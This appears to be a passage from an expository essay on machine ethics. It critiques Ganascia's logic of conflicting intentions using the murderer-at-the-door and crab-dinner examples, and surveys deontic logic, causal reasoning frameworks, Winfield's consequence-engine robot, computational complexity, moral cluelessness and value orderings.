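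Under the printed definition, α supports ¬φ whenever α does not lead to φ. A contradictory set would then have to both lead to φ and not lead to φ, which is impossible, so every set would pass the test and the agent would set out both to lie and to tell the truth. The definition works if we treat ¬lie as a separate statement, which α supports only when ¬lie is among its consequences. The set {lie, ¬lie} then leads to both statements and fails the test.

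The clause about what the agent intends also needs a change, because it considers the members of α one at a time. Suppose a cleaning robot intends to pour out bleach, to pour out ammonia and to keep the air safe to breathe. Under one of its consequential rules, bleach and ammonia together lead to a poisonous gas, but neither does alone. On the printed definition, the robot therefore does not intend the gas, and the test misses the conflict with keeping the air safe. The robot should check what α leads to as a whole.

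Definition 5 then defines a maximal non-conflicting subset, or consistent option, as a subset of the conflict set that passes the test but would fail it if the agent added any other intention from the conflict set.

Requiring the largest such sets stops the agent from dropping intentions for no reason. Suppose the robot at the door is also about to make tea. Its conflict set is {lie, ¬lie, make tea}, and its options are {lie, make tea} and {¬lie, make tea}. Without the requirement, it could leave out the tea or even do nothing, since the empty set contains no contradiction. Each further unrelated conflict of this kind doubles the number of options, so ten conflicts produce 1,024 options.

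### The lie

With these repairs, the murderer's question gives the options {lie} and {¬lie}. When the agent adds consequences, {¬lie} becomes {¬lie, murder}. These are the results Ganascia reports.

However, he wrongly presents them as the largest consistent subsets of {lie, ¬lie, murder}. The set {lie, murder} is consistent, since you can lie and the murderer can still find your friend. It is larger than {lie}, so {lie} is not one of the largest consistent subsets. If the agent used {lie, murder} as an option, both of its options would include murder, and it would lose its reason for lying.

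The agent gets the right answer if it follows Definition 5 strictly and takes subsets only of the intentions that fired. No behaviour rule produces an intention to murder, so an option includes a murder only when its acts lead to one.

The consequential rule is also too broad. As Ganascia writes it, telling the truth leads to a murder no matter who is asking, so a robot that used it would have as much reason to lie to the postman as to a murderer. A better rule would be {a murderer asks, ¬lie} → murder, which combines a perceived fact with an act. But under Definition 1 the agent collects consequences from the acts alone, without consulting its store of facts, so this rule would never apply.

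The remedy is to let the conditions of a consequential rule come from perceived facts as well as acts. At least one condition should still be an act or the consequence of an act. Otherwise, a rule that dark clouds lead to rain would make rain a consequence of everything the agent does.

### The crab dinner

Ganascia's other example is a dinner at which the host serves crab. The guest has two behaviour rules and two consequential rules:

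- {behave as a guest} | {} ⇒ ¬eat with fingers
- {behave as a guest} | {host serves crab} ⇒ eat crab
- {eat crab} → eat with fingers
- {host serves crab, ¬eat crab} → hurt host

If we read both kinds of arrow as an ordinary "if … then", we can derive that the guest eats with his fingers and that he does not. Ganascia avoids this contradiction by splitting the intentions into two options. In one, the guest eats the crab with his fingers. In the other, he keeps his fingers clean, refuses the crab and hurts his host. He should eat the crab if, by his values, hurting the host is worse than using his fingers.

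The printed definitions give a different result, although most of us would see the situation this way. The paper puts "behave as a guest" among the perceived facts, but the rules require it to be a desire, so we must first move it to the desires. Both behaviour rules then fire, and the conflict set is {¬eat with fingers, eat crab}. These intentions clash because eating crab leads to using fingers. The options are therefore {eat crab}, which becomes {eat crab, eat with fingers}, and {¬eat with fingers}, which stays as it is.

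A person easily infers that a guest who won't use his fingers can't eat the crab by reasoning backwards from "eating crab leads to using fingers", but under Definition 1 the agent reasons only forwards. Its second option therefore doesn't include refusing the crab, or the hurt to the host that would follow from refusing. The agent would compare using its fingers with not using them and would not eat the crab, however badly its designers had ranked hurting the host.

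Ganascia's own working starts from all three statements (eating with fingers, eating crab, hurting the host) and their negations, but this does not help. Even if the agent can use the fact that the host serves crab, it finds five consistent sets that it cannot enlarge, instead of two. In one, the guest eats the crab with his fingers and hurts the host. In another, he does not eat with his fingers or hurt the host, but he neither eats the crab nor refuses it.

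Letting the agent reason backwards along every consequential rule has strange results. For example, the rule that refusing crab hurts a host who serves it becomes, in reverse, the rule that if you refuse crab and do not hurt the host, the host is not serving crab. A guest who had not yet seen the food and intended neither to eat crab nor to hurt anyone would conclude that these intentions lead the host to serve something else.

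A safer approach is to copy the lying example, in which separate rules propose the lie and the truth. Suppose we add the rule {behave as a guest} | {host serves crab} ⇒ ¬eat crab. A wish to behave as a guest is an odd reason for refusing the food, so a designer might prefer another desire. The conflict set is now {¬eat with fingers, eat crab, ¬eat crab}, and its maximal consistent subsets are {eat crab} and {¬eat with fingers, ¬eat crab}. If consequential rules can also use perceived facts, the agent derives exactly the two options in the paper.

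This repair requires the designers to think of every alternative and write a rule that proposes it. For the machine that has only the rules "do not lie" and "do not let people die", the conflict set when the murderer calls is {¬lie, ¬murder}. One option is to tell the truth, which leads to a murder. The other is {¬murder}, which doesn't include a lie. The machine could choose to prevent the murder and still have no answer to give at the door. A householder might think of stalling or calling the neighbours, but Ganascia's agent considers these options only if some rule proposes them.

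Ganascia also describes a guest who has resolved, perhaps for religious reasons, never to eat crab. In this case, eating the crab leads to breaking the resolution instead of to using fingers. Breaking the resolution is worse than hurting the host, so the guest refuses. Ganascia gives the value against breaking the resolution but no behaviour rule for keeping it. He presumably meant to include one, since he describes the structure as identical to that of the first dinner. The rule is needed because values only rank options and never create intentions. Without it, "eat crab" would be the guest's only intention, and he would eat the crab without noticing any conflict.

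### Why standard deontic logic rules out dilemmas

Ganascia meant these options to address a defect in standard deontic logic, which does not allow for dilemmas. According to the chapter *Deontic Logic*, logicians no longer consider this system a standard. But most of the alternatives start from its treatment of conflict.

The formula Op means "it is obligatory that p". On the usual account, Op is true when p holds in all ideal possible worlds. The logic requires at least one ideal world, so you cannot have both a duty to lie and a duty not to lie, because you would have to do both in every ideal world.

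The same result follows from two principles. One is that duties combine, so that if you ought to do p and ought to do q, you ought to do both. The other is that no contradiction is obligatory. If you had a duty to lie and a duty not to lie, the first principle would give you a duty to lie and not lie, which the second rules out. Many presentations take the result as an axiom, called D or, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic*, "No Conflicts". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*, it clearly rules out explicit moral dilemmas.

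The contradiction in the case of the murderer's question is implicit, because the two duties concern different things, a lie and a death. In standard deontic logic, whatever necessarily follows from something obligatory is also obligatory. If telling the truth unavoidably leads to a murder, then a duty to tell the truth implies a duty that there be a murder. This contradicts the duty that there be none, so anyone who accepts both original duties has to give up part of the logic.

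One assumption we could give up is that any two worlds can be compared. Goble (2003), in *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic Part I*, showed that standard deontic logic corresponds to rankings of worlds that are reflexive, transitive and connected. A ranking is connected if, of any two worlds, at least one is as good as the other. Dropping these requirements gives a weaker logic in which duties can conflict. Roughly, something is obligatory in this logic if it holds in some world and in every world that ranks at least as high. If you cannot compare a world in which you lie with one in which your friend dies, you may have both a duty to lie and a duty not to lie.

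### "Intended" in place of "obligatory"

Ganascia kept the principles and changed what they apply to. The conflict set may contain contradictory intentions, but each consistent option, he claimed, obeys the main principles of standard deontic logic once "the agent intends" replaces "it is obligatory". He listed four, writing I for "the agent intends", Π and Π′ for plans, ∧ for "and" and ⊥ for a contradiction:

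- D: ¬I(⊥), or the agent does not intend a contradiction.
- M: I(Π ∧ Π′) → (I(Π) ∧ I(Π′)), or if it intends two things together, it intends each.
- C: (I(Π) ∧ I(Π′)) → I(Π ∧ Π′), or if it intends each of two things, it intends them together.
- R: Π → I(Π).

D holds because Definition 5 excludes contradictory sets. M and C hold because, under Definition 4, an option supports a combined plan exactly when it supports each part. R holds because Definition 4 also makes "the agent intends Π" true of an option exactly when Π is true of it.

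Ganascia's D is the claim that no single contradiction is obligatory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this from the claim that no two duties conflict, which is the axiom usually called D. In a logic where duties did not combine, the first claim could hold without the second. But Ganascia also has C, and C and D together exclude conflicts within an option.

Elsewhere, the paper treats not intending to do something as the same as intending not to do it. This would make the ban on conflicting intentions trivial, because "if you intend to lie, you do not intend not to lie" would become "if you intend to lie, you intend to lie". People also often have no intention either way, as with most dinner guests, who neither intend to sing nor intend not to.

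R is the oddest of the four and is not part of standard deontic logic. If we put "obligatory" back in, it becomes the principle that whatever is the case ought to be the case, which implies that if the murderer has killed your friend, he ought to have done so.

The first formal deontic logic, which the Austrian philosopher Ernst Mally published in 1926, had this consequence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mally’s Deontic Logic*, Karl Menger proved in 1939 that in Mally's system a thing is obligatory if and only if it is the case. Menger objected that one could then insert or delete the sign for "ought" anywhere in a formula without changing anything. Almost all later deontic logicians have agreed that this is unacceptable. Ganascia may have had in mind the rule of necessitation, which belongs to standard deontic logic and makes only the theorems of logic obligatory.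 By this rule it is obligatory that you either lie or do not lie, which is harmless.

R is less alarming in Ganascia's model than in Mally's, because Π on its own means that the option supports Π, not that Π has happened. R then means that the agent intends whatever its option leads to. But this makes the sign for intention as redundant as Mally's sign for "ought".

R would also cause trouble if we fixed the crab dinner example by adding the perceived facts to each option, because the guest would then count as intending that his host serve crab. The facts should serve as conditions of consequential rules without being part of the option.

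An option can obey all four principles and still be terrible. The option {¬lie, murder} obeys them, and when we translate "intends" back into "ought", it follows that the murder ought to happen. Ganascia noted that values play no part at this stage. He defended the translation by saying that we must treat an ethical robot's intentions as obligatory. This might be reasonable for the option the robot adopts, but it is strange for one it is about to reject. The proofs establish only that each option is free of contradictions, which Definition 5 already required.

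### Consistent subsets in van Fraassen and Horty

The idea of sorting conflicting norms into consistent groups is older than Ganascia's paper. In "Values and the Heart's Command" (1973), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued against the assumption that moral dilemmas are impossible and sketched an alternative to standard deontic logic. He wanted a duty to lie and a duty not to lie to be able to hold at the same time without implying a duty to do both.

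Van Fraassen could not simply give up combining duties. If you ought to lock the door and you ought to feed the cat, you presumably ought to do both. The logicians van der Torre and Tan explain that he considered a restricted principle, "consistent aggregation", on which duties combine only if the result is consistent.

The restriction is not enough if we also accept that you ought to do whatever follows from what you ought to do. Suppose you ought to lie and ought not to lie. From "you ought to lie" it follows that you ought to lie or sing, because lying is one way of doing that. Not lying is consistent with lying or singing, so the restriction allows us to combine these two duties. Together they imply that you ought to sing, and the same argument could create a duty to do almost anything else.

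The argument goes wrong because it combines the command not to lie with a slightly disguised version of the command to lie. We can block it by sorting the original commands into consistent groups and counting something as a duty only if it follows from a single group. Singing follows from neither {lie} nor {¬lie}. Van Fraassen wondered whether he needed a language for talking directly about commands. Ganascia's agent avoids the duty to sing for the same reason, provided it builds its options from the intentions that fired.

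Horty's *Moral dilemmas and nonmonotonic logic* (1994) connected van Fraassen's approach with default logic, a non-monotonic logic whose rules hold unless something defeats them. A set of default rules can have several "extensions". Each extension follows as many of the rules as it consistently can and contains no conclusions that the rules and logic do not support, as the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Horty's later book, *Reasons as Defaults*, explains. In the standard example, Quakers are pacifists by default and Republicans are not. Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican, so he is a pacifist in one extension and not in the other.

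Ganascia's treatment of the lie lacked the ban on unsupported conclusions. This ban excludes {lie, murder} because no rule leads from the lie to a murder.

We still have to decide what a person's duties are when there are several extensions. We could count something as a duty if it appears in at least one extension, in which case you ought to lie to the murderer and also ought not to, or only if it appears in all of them, in which case you have no duty either way. The first definition describes the dilemma well and the second is suitably cautious, but neither determines what you should say. Ganascia's agent has to say something, so it then ranks its options by their worst consequences.

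*Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar construction for robots. A robot faces a moral conflict when no plan satisfies all its values. It can respond by "temporarily forgetting" some values until a plan can satisfy the rest, and we can ask it to forget no more than necessary.

Requiring a robot to drop no more values than necessary leaves much undecided. In an example from Grandi and colleagues, a robot cannot both avoid killing humans and avoid leaving the door open. It can keep either value by dropping the other, so both choices meet the requirement. Grandi and colleagues therefore put values into tiers, and the robot consults a lower tier only when the higher ones do not decide the matter. The robot also works out what each plan would do from a complete description of the starting situation, so the facts of the situation automatically affect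 the results. Ganascia's Definition 1 leaves those facts out.

### What a defeated duty leaves behind

Suppose you promised to meet a friend at noon, but on the way you stopped to help an injured cyclist. You did the right thing, yet you still owe your friend an explanation and perhaps an apology. Philosophers call what is left over a moral remainder.

Bernard Williams made the best-known case for remainders in "Ethical Consistency" (1965). He thought conflicts between duties resemble conflicts between desires more than conflicts between beliefs. When you discover that two of your beliefs conflict, you have reason to think one is false, and you lose nothing by dropping it. But a desire you decide not to act on may survive as regret for what you missed, and a duty that another duty outweighs may survive in a similar way. Williams was prepared to reject the principle that duties combine, which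 is Ganascia's C.

Ruth Barcan Marcus, in "Moral Dilemmas and Consistency" (1980), agreed that the losing duty still holds after a dilemma is settled. In her view, moral rules are consistent if people could obey all of them in some possible circumstances. A dilemma therefore need not show that the rules are flawed. She thought that guilt about the unmet duty can be appropriate, and that it gives us a reason to arrange our lives so that fewer dilemmas arise.

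Once Ganascia's agent has chosen {lie}, it drops the intention to tell the truth and keeps no trace of that duty. Its intentions are then the same as those of an agent that never had a rule proposing the truth.

Many philosophers would not object to this. Heck (2005) recalls the usual argument against conflicting obligations, which is that the relevant obligations are those we have all things considered, and these cannot conflict. On this view, your promise gave you only a provisional duty to meet your friend, which lapsed when you saw the cyclist. But the argument does not explain why you owe your friend anything afterwards, so we need to add a new duty that arises because you broke the promise.

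Standard deontic logic has well-known trouble with duties of this kind. Suppose you ought to keep your promise, and it ought to be that if you keep it you do not apologise. Suppose also that if you break it you ought to apologise, and that you do break it. The first two claims imply that you ought not to apologise, and the last two imply that you ought to. The four claims are therefore inconsistent in this logic, although they seem compatible.

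Ganascia's agent could handle a broken promise better if its designers added the rule {make amends} | {promise broken} ⇒ apologise, which fires once the broken promise is among the facts the agent perceives. No rule against apologising has to fire at that point, so there is no clash. But the designers would have to write such a rule for every kind of breach, and the agent would still not represent the apology as something it owes because of the earlier duty.

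A more general solution would be for the agent to store the intentions that are in the conflict set but not in its chosen option. After you help the cyclist, the stored intention is to meet your friend, which is a sensible basis for an apology. After you lie to the murderer, the stored intention is to tell him the truth, but hardly anyone thinks you owe him an apology. Constant could explain the difference, since he held that the murderer never had a right to the truth, whereas your friend had a right to your company at noon. To draw this distinction, the agent would need to know to whom it owes each duty and whether the situation outweighed or cancelled that duty. Ganascia's behaviour rules don't contain this information.

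## How the agent knows what its actions will lead to

Ganascia's agent can predict that telling the truth leads to a murder only because its designers gave it the consequential rule {¬lie} → murder. It can chain such rules together, but it can't predict consequences that don't follow from them.

The rule about the murder leaves out a lot. The murderer may not believe the answer, but the rule cannot express that the murder is only probable. It doesn't specify when the murder would happen, so the agent cannot tell whether it could still warn the friend. It makes the murder follow automatically from telling the truth, although another person has to decide to commit it. Because ¬lie stands for telling the truth, the agent cannot represent saying nothing, which might have consequences of its own. If the murderer would also kill the neighbours, the agent will ignore this unless somebody has listed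 it as a consequence.

Researchers still give agents causal statements of this kind. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) presents a logic for machine ethics with laws of the form "agent *a*'s doing or omitting action *b* causes φ". Someone has to supply each law. Alternatively, the agent can infer what its acts would cause from a description of how the world works, or simulate each act and observe the result.

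### Inferring consequences from events

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, objected that earlier programs stated the link between an act and its outcome instead of inferring it. Their main example was a program by Pereira and colleagues that forbids intentional killing. The program determines whether an act is an intentional killing by looking up a statement, written for that specific act, that the act ends in one. So the programmer does most of the moral reasoning, and each new dilemma needs a new program. Berreby and her colleagues also criticized, more broadly, models that put ethical information directly into the decision process, and they included Ganascia's own 2015 chapter among these. His rule about the murder is open to the same objection.

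The account splits the agent's reasoning into four models. Two cover only facts about what happens and what causes what. The other two add values and determine which acts are permissible.

The model of what happens describes the state of the world at any time as a set of facts, called fluents because they can change. Each event has preconditions, the fluents that must hold for it to occur, and effects, the fluents it makes true or false. An action occurs only if the agent performs it, whereas an automatic event occurs as soon as its preconditions hold. Most fluents stay true until an event ends them, so the designers don't have to restate at every step that, for example, a house is still standing. The program runs a separate simulation for each action under consideration and records what happens at each moment.

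In one example, a doctor has three experimental treatments for a harrowing disease. Suppose she gives one of them, Alpha, to 100 patients at time 0.

1. The treatment has the effect that 20 patients react badly. This fluent holds at time 1.
2. The bad reaction is the precondition of an automatic event in which those 20 patients die, so they die at time 1.
3. The causal model goes through this record. It counts a fluent as a consequence of an event that brings it about, and an event as a consequence of a fluent that is one of its preconditions, provided that both actually obtain.
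4. The bad reaction is therefore a consequence of the treatment, the deaths are a consequence of the bad reaction, and so the deaths are a consequence of the treatment.

The resulting record of causes and effects is the causal trace. It can hold information that a list of final outcomes would leave out. Another treatment, Gamma, cures 50 patients and kills 30, but 30 of the cures depend on organs taken from the 30 dead. The trace shows that the deaths led to those cures. Some moral principles forbid using a harm as a means, and a program needs the trace to apply them.

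We could describe the murderer's question in the same terms. The effect of telling the truth is that the caller knows where your friend is. The killing is an automatic event with two preconditions: the caller is a murderer, and he knows where your friend is. If the caller is the postman, the first precondition is false, so the killing does not happen.

But somebody still had to write that a murderer who knows where his victim is will kill him. Replacing one long causal statement with several short ones is an improvement, because the designers can reuse the short ones in other situations, where they may combine in ways nobody worked out beforehand. It falls short of the declared aim of moving the burden of moral reasoning "comprehensively" from the programmer to the program, because the program cannot discover a causal link that the designers left out. The murderer also has no choice in this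 model, since he kills whenever the preconditions hold.

The 2017 program also leaves out chance and treats it as certain that exactly 20 of the 100 patients will die. In a French journal version, *Cadre déclaratif modulaire d’évaluation d’actions selon différents principes éthiques* (2018), Berreby and her colleagues explained the certainty by giving the disease six variants. Each treatment has a fixed effect on each variant. The doctor knows how common the variants are but not which patient has which, so she can work out the totals for 100 patients. If she had a single patient, she would have to weigh a 15% chance of a cure against a 20% chance of death, and the model cannot represent either probability. The article left uncertain effects, other agents and incomplete observation to future work.

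### Omissions and simultaneous causes

An agent can also do harm by failing to act. If a robot stands by while a child drowns, a record of events alone contains nothing the robot did. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2018), in *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics*, therefore added to the record the actions an agent chooses not to perform, so that omissions could have consequences too. Their agent can also check whether an outcome was avoidable, and whether the agent itself made it unavoidable. *ACE modular framework for computational ethics* (2021), from the same research group, handles omissions and simultaneous actions together.

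Simultaneous actions make it harder to say who caused what. Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022), in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, criticised two shortcuts that programmers often take with the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one. Some programmers encode the one death as an effect of pulling the lever, which treats pulling it as equivalent to shooting that person. Others compare the world before and after and attribute every change to the person at the lever, so if a hitman shoots one of the people before the trolley arrives, they attribute that death to the person at the lever too.

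This second mistake would be especially damaging for an agent that looks only at the worst consequence of each option. Suppose someone commits an unrelated murder across town while the robot is answering the door. If the robot counts that murder as a consequence of each of its options, then every option has a murder as its worst consequence, and the robot has no reason to lie to save your friend.

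Sarmiento and his colleagues illustrated their own approach with a polluted river. A village gets its drinking water from a plant that can handle only a limited amount of pollution. Upstream, one factory makes loudspeakers and another makes life-saving medicine. The medicine factory's waste is normally harmless because a separate plant treats it, but that plant has broken down. Either factory's waste is now enough to leave the village without water. Both factories start production at the same time, and the village loses its water.

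Under the but-for test, which is common in law, an act caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. The village would have lost its water if either the loudspeaker factory or the medicine factory had operated alone. So by this test neither factory caused the harm, which is hard to believe.

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a different test, called the NESS test, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, an act is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that actually held and were together sufficient for the harm. One sufficient set contains the loudspeaker production, and another contains the medicine production and the broken treatment plant. Each factory's production is necessary to its own set, so both are causes. If the loudspeaker factory had started a few hours earlier, it would have been the only cause, since the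 village would already have lost its water when the second lot of waste arrived.

Sarmiento and his colleagues wrote a version of this test as a logic program. It counts a fluent as an actual effect of an event only if the fluent was not already true, so pressing a switch does not count as causing a light to be on if the light was already on. The published 2017 code did not check whether the fluent was already true.

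Wright's NESS test comes from the law of liability, where the question is who caused a harm that has already happened, not what to do next. Suppose the program running the loudspeaker factory knows for certain that the medicine factory is about to start. If it held back, the villagers would lose their jobs and the water would be lost anyway. An agent that used the NESS test to attribute consequences to its options would still count the loss of water against starting production, and so might hold back. Comparing what the world would be like under each option avoids this mistake. But if the programs running two loudspeaker factories each assume that the other factory will pollute the river regardless, both will start production, and the village will lose water that it would have kept if both had held back.

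Sarmiento, Bourgne and Ganascia (2025), in *Formalising Overdetermination in a Labelled Transition System*, went on to classify cases in which more than one cause would have been enough. In one, an assassin poisons a desert traveller's canteen, a second assassin empties it before the traveller can drink, and the traveller dies of thirst. Researchers disagree about what caused what in such cases, and the classification is meant to help them compare their definitions of a cause. Other researchers also use the NESS test. *AUDITA* (2026) describes a method for tracing bad outcomes in systems of several autonomous agents, and proves that on one class of models the method identifies the same causes as the NESS test.

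The 2025 formalism allows events to happen at the same time but assumes that the same events in the same circumstances always have the same result. *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (2024) drops that assumption but allows only one action at a time. The robot at the door would need a formalism that allows both simultaneous actions and more than one possible result, since the murderer is acting too and might do any of several things.

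### A robot that simulates its options

Roboticists can also predict consequences by simulating the robot and its surroundings. Winfield, Blum and Liu built a robot that does this, described in *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014), and called its simulator a "consequence engine".

In one example, a robot and a human are both near a hole in the ground. The robot simulates each of its possible next moves and scores the result for itself and for the human, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

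| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to human |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

The human's safety depends on what the robot does, so the robot chooses the move that is least dangerous for her. It moves ahead and to the right and bumps into her before she reaches the hole. If she would be equally safe whatever the robot did, it would choose the move that is safest for itself.

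In the experiments, both the ethical robot and the "human" were wheeled robots called e-pucks. The "human" could avoid obstacles but could not detect the hole, a virtual square 60 cm across in a larger arena. Every half second, the ethical robot simulated about 30 possible moves, looking ten seconds ahead. It relied on a laptop to run the simulation and a motion-tracking system to supply the robots' positions.

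When the ethical robot was alone, it reached its goal every time without falling into the hole. When a second robot, standing in for a human, headed for the hole, the ethical robot left its path, deflected the second robot, and then carried on to its goal. It succeeded in every run, though the paper does not give the number of runs.

Winfield and his colleagues then sent two "humans" towards the hole at once, from the same distance. In 33 runs, the robot rescued at least one of them about 58% of the time and both of them 9% of the time. In one of the failures, it tried to save both at once and reached neither. In a 2014 blog post, *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*, Winfield described the robot's behaviour in a failed run as "dithering".

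The successes were partly luck. The robots never started at exactly the same place or time, so the simulation sometimes detected danger to one "human" slightly before the other, and the robot went to help that one. Winfield and his colleagues could have added a rule for choosing between the two, but they declined because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds.

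This is reasonable if the question is whom to save. But part of the failure looks like an engineering problem. The robot started deliberating again every half second and did not stick to its earlier choice. If it had picked one "human" at random and kept going, it would probably have rescued someone more often. Many belief-desire-intention agents keep an intention until they have a reason to drop it, which would have helped here.

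Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) later applied the same approach to a new kind of robot, the small humanoid NAO, with a second NAO standing in for the human. They reported four experiments in which the robot used simulated consequences to follow Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. These experiments were not a strict replication of the earlier work.

Simulation fills some of the gaps in Ganascia's rules. It represents time, and it calculates from everyone's position and movement that going ahead and right saves the human, so nobody had to write a rule for this. Frequent updates also correct many small errors. However, a simulator contains only what its builders put in. The 2014 robot had a fixed model of its arena and could not respond if the surroundings changed. Its simulation also kept the other robot moving in a straight line at its current speed, which works for an e-puck but would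 be useless for predicting whether a murderer will believe a lie.

In a 2015 Robohub post, Winfield reported the opinion of the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, who had read the paper. She thought the robot could attend to one kind of moral consideration, since nearly everyone agrees that consequences matter to some extent. She did not think this meant it could choose the right action all things considered.

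### How hard it is to find the best plan

Suppose prediction were perfect. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, imagined an agent with an oracle that gives the moral value of any outcome in a single step, and asked how much computation the agent would still have to do.

If the agent only has to choose one action, it asks about each action once and takes the best, so twice as many actions mean twice as many questions. But agents usually perform several actions, and the value of a combination may differ from the sum of its parts. For example, locking the door and calling the police may each be sensible, but doing both could lock the police out. To be sure of finding the best plan, the agent has to ask about every combination.

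With *n* possible actions, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations that contain at least one action, so four actions give 15. If order matters too, as it often does, four actions give 64 possible plans, and ten give almost ten million. The difficulty comes from the number of plans, so it is the same whether the value is total happiness or the badness of the worst consequence.

Winfield's robot avoided the problem by considering only its next move. If it had considered every combination of 30 actions, it would have had 1,073,741,823 plans to simulate. At its speed of about 60 simulations a second, this would have taken nearly seven months, even if simulating a whole plan took no more time than simulating a single move.

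Stenseke concluded that perfect moral machines are impossible, but this result concerns agents that must be certain of finding the best plan, and Stenseke noted that small problems stay manageable. Stenseke also found similar difficulties for agents that follow duties or learn virtues, so the result does not favour consequentialism's rivals. Many consequentialists would add that their theory is an account of what makes an act right, not a method for deliberating, and that an agent that examines a billion plans while someone falls into a hole is not bringing about good consequences. They still need to explain which shortcuts an agent should take. An agent that settles for a fairly good plan may miss one that would have saved a life, and it will not know how much worse its choice was.

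### Effects nobody can foresee

The effects of an act can last for centuries. If you lie to the murderer and your friend lives, he may have children and grandchildren. Eventually, thousands of people may exist because of your lie, and some of them may do great good or great harm.

In "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000), the philosopher James Lenman objected that if an act's total consequences determine whether it is right, we hardly ever know which acts are right. He imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman on a whim, making it possible for her distant descendant Adolf Hitler to be born. Judged by all its consequences, sparing her looks like a disaster. Lenman thought the case was unusual only because we know how it turned out. Any act that affects who is born may have enormous effects, and we can see only a tiny part of the total.

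A common reply is that we should judge an act by the effects the agent had reason to expect. We have no more reason to expect your friend's descendants to start a massacre than to prevent one, so the unknown effects cancel out, leaving the murder you can foresee. Lenman doubted that ignorance justifies treating such possibilities as equally likely.

In "Cluelessness" (2016), Hilary Greaves accepted the reply for cases in which the unknown effects are symmetrical. She thought the difficult cases are those in which we have specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and do not know how to weigh them. For example, giving people bed nets prevents deaths from malaria, but it may also change the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this would be good and that it would be bad. These effects do not cancel out, and we cannot tell whether they are good or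 bad overall.

A single lie to a murderer seems to belong with the symmetrical cases. Selling a million robots that will lie whenever their values favour it is more like giving out bed nets, because the designers have real reasons on both sides and no obvious way to weigh them. The lies would save some people, but they might also make everyone distrust what robots say, including warnings about a fire. Kant had a similar worry that lies make people stop believing declarations.

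Ganascia's agent needs some limit on which effects count. Almost any act could conceivably lead to a catastrophe, so if the agent had to consider everything conceivable, the worst consequence of every option would be about equally bad. To decide which effects are foreseeable, we would have to ask what a careful designer would have included in the agent's rules. The agent itself foresees only what its rules contain, so if we judged it by its own foresight, its designers could make its conduct look better by deleting rules about harm. A careful designer would probably include the risk that a murderer who hears the truth will use it, but hardly anyone would include the risk that the friend has slipped out of the house and will meet the murderer in the street.

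## Where the values come from and what they can express

Ganascia's agent works out the consequences of its options, then determines which are worse using only the value order. This order is a partial list of comparisons, such as "murder ≻ lie", that its designers supply.

### Comparing outcomes in pairs

In his 2007 paper, Ganascia separated an agent's values from its knowledge of consequences. He thought that science can contribute to ethics by improving this knowledge, but that the values depend on the agent's culture, social surroundings or personal commitments. He did not try to justify any system of values, whether utilitarian, Epicurean or religious.

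An agent needs to know whether lying or murder is worse, not just that both are bad. The program for the murderer's question split evenly between telling the truth and lying until a rule was added, without justification, that a lie is better than a murder. Without that rule, lying and murder each count as worse than the other. The program then treats telling the truth as just unless something marks it as unjust, and as unjust unless something marks it as just, so the solver can reach either conclusion.

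A richer program could derive the missing comparison from a theory of value, such as one based on how much harm each thing does. But someone would then have to choose the theory and the measure of harm.

Writing the comparisons is also a lot of work. Ten outcomes make 45 pairs, and 100 make 4,950. If the designers can rank all 100 from least bad to worst, the 99 comparisons between neighbours imply the rest, but they still have to find the right place for each outcome. A household robot would need far more than 100 outcomes, since lying to a murderer, lying to a child about a dead pet and lying to the tax office are presumably not equally bad.

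The value order doesn't record why a pair is missing from its list. The designer may think the two things are equally bad, she may think nobody can compare them, or she may never have considered them. The reason matters because it affects what the agent should do. If two broken promises are equally bad, the agent can toss a coin, and any small extra harm on one side should decide it. If the designer cannot compare betraying a friend's secret with letting his business fail, adding a little rudeness to one side will not help her decide, and the agent should probably ask someone.

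Even a complete order would leave out how much worse one thing is than another. "Murder ≻ lie" and "lie ≻ rudeness" have the same form, although most people would lie to prevent a murder far more readily than they would risk being rude to avoid a lie.

### Values as named goods

Designers can avoid many of these comparisons by ranking values instead of outcomes. Bench-Capon labels each change from one state of the world to another by whether it promotes, demotes or does not affect each value. The agent has preferences among the values. In his main example, based on the fable of the ant and the grasshopper, working in summer demotes pleasure and playing promotes it, but anyone who played has no food in winter and dies unless a worker shares. Whether to play therefore depends partly on how the agent ranks pleasure against life.

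When a killer comes to the door looking for a friend, lying promotes life and demotes truthfulness, so a robot that prefers life to truthfulness should lie. The same preference applies whether the killer carries a knife or poison. If a caller wants to blind the friend instead, the designers can label that as damage to his health. With six values, there are only 15 pairs to compare.

The labels are crude, however, because they record that an act promotes life but not by how much or with what probability. A robot that always prefers life to truthfulness would therefore have a reason to lie to its owner about the weather if the lie made him slightly more likely to stay off the roads.

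Bench-Capon's labels, unlike a bare symbol for murder, can also specify whose life or pleasure is at stake. He uses this to define some virtues and vices. For example, an agent is selfish if it prefers its own less basic needs to someone else's more basic ones.

Bench-Capon regards the preferences as subjective. He points out that Achilles chose glory and an early death over a long, obscure life, and no one thinks worse of him for it. For a less personal basis, he turns to the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, which runs from food and shelter through safety, belonging and esteem to self-fulfilment. If more basic needs come first, agents should work in summer.

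The hierarchy would also support the lie, but only if we add a moral premise, since the friend's survival is at the bottom level and trust is two levels up. Maslow was describing human motivation. Hungry people look for food before esteem, but that does not show that hunger matters more morally.

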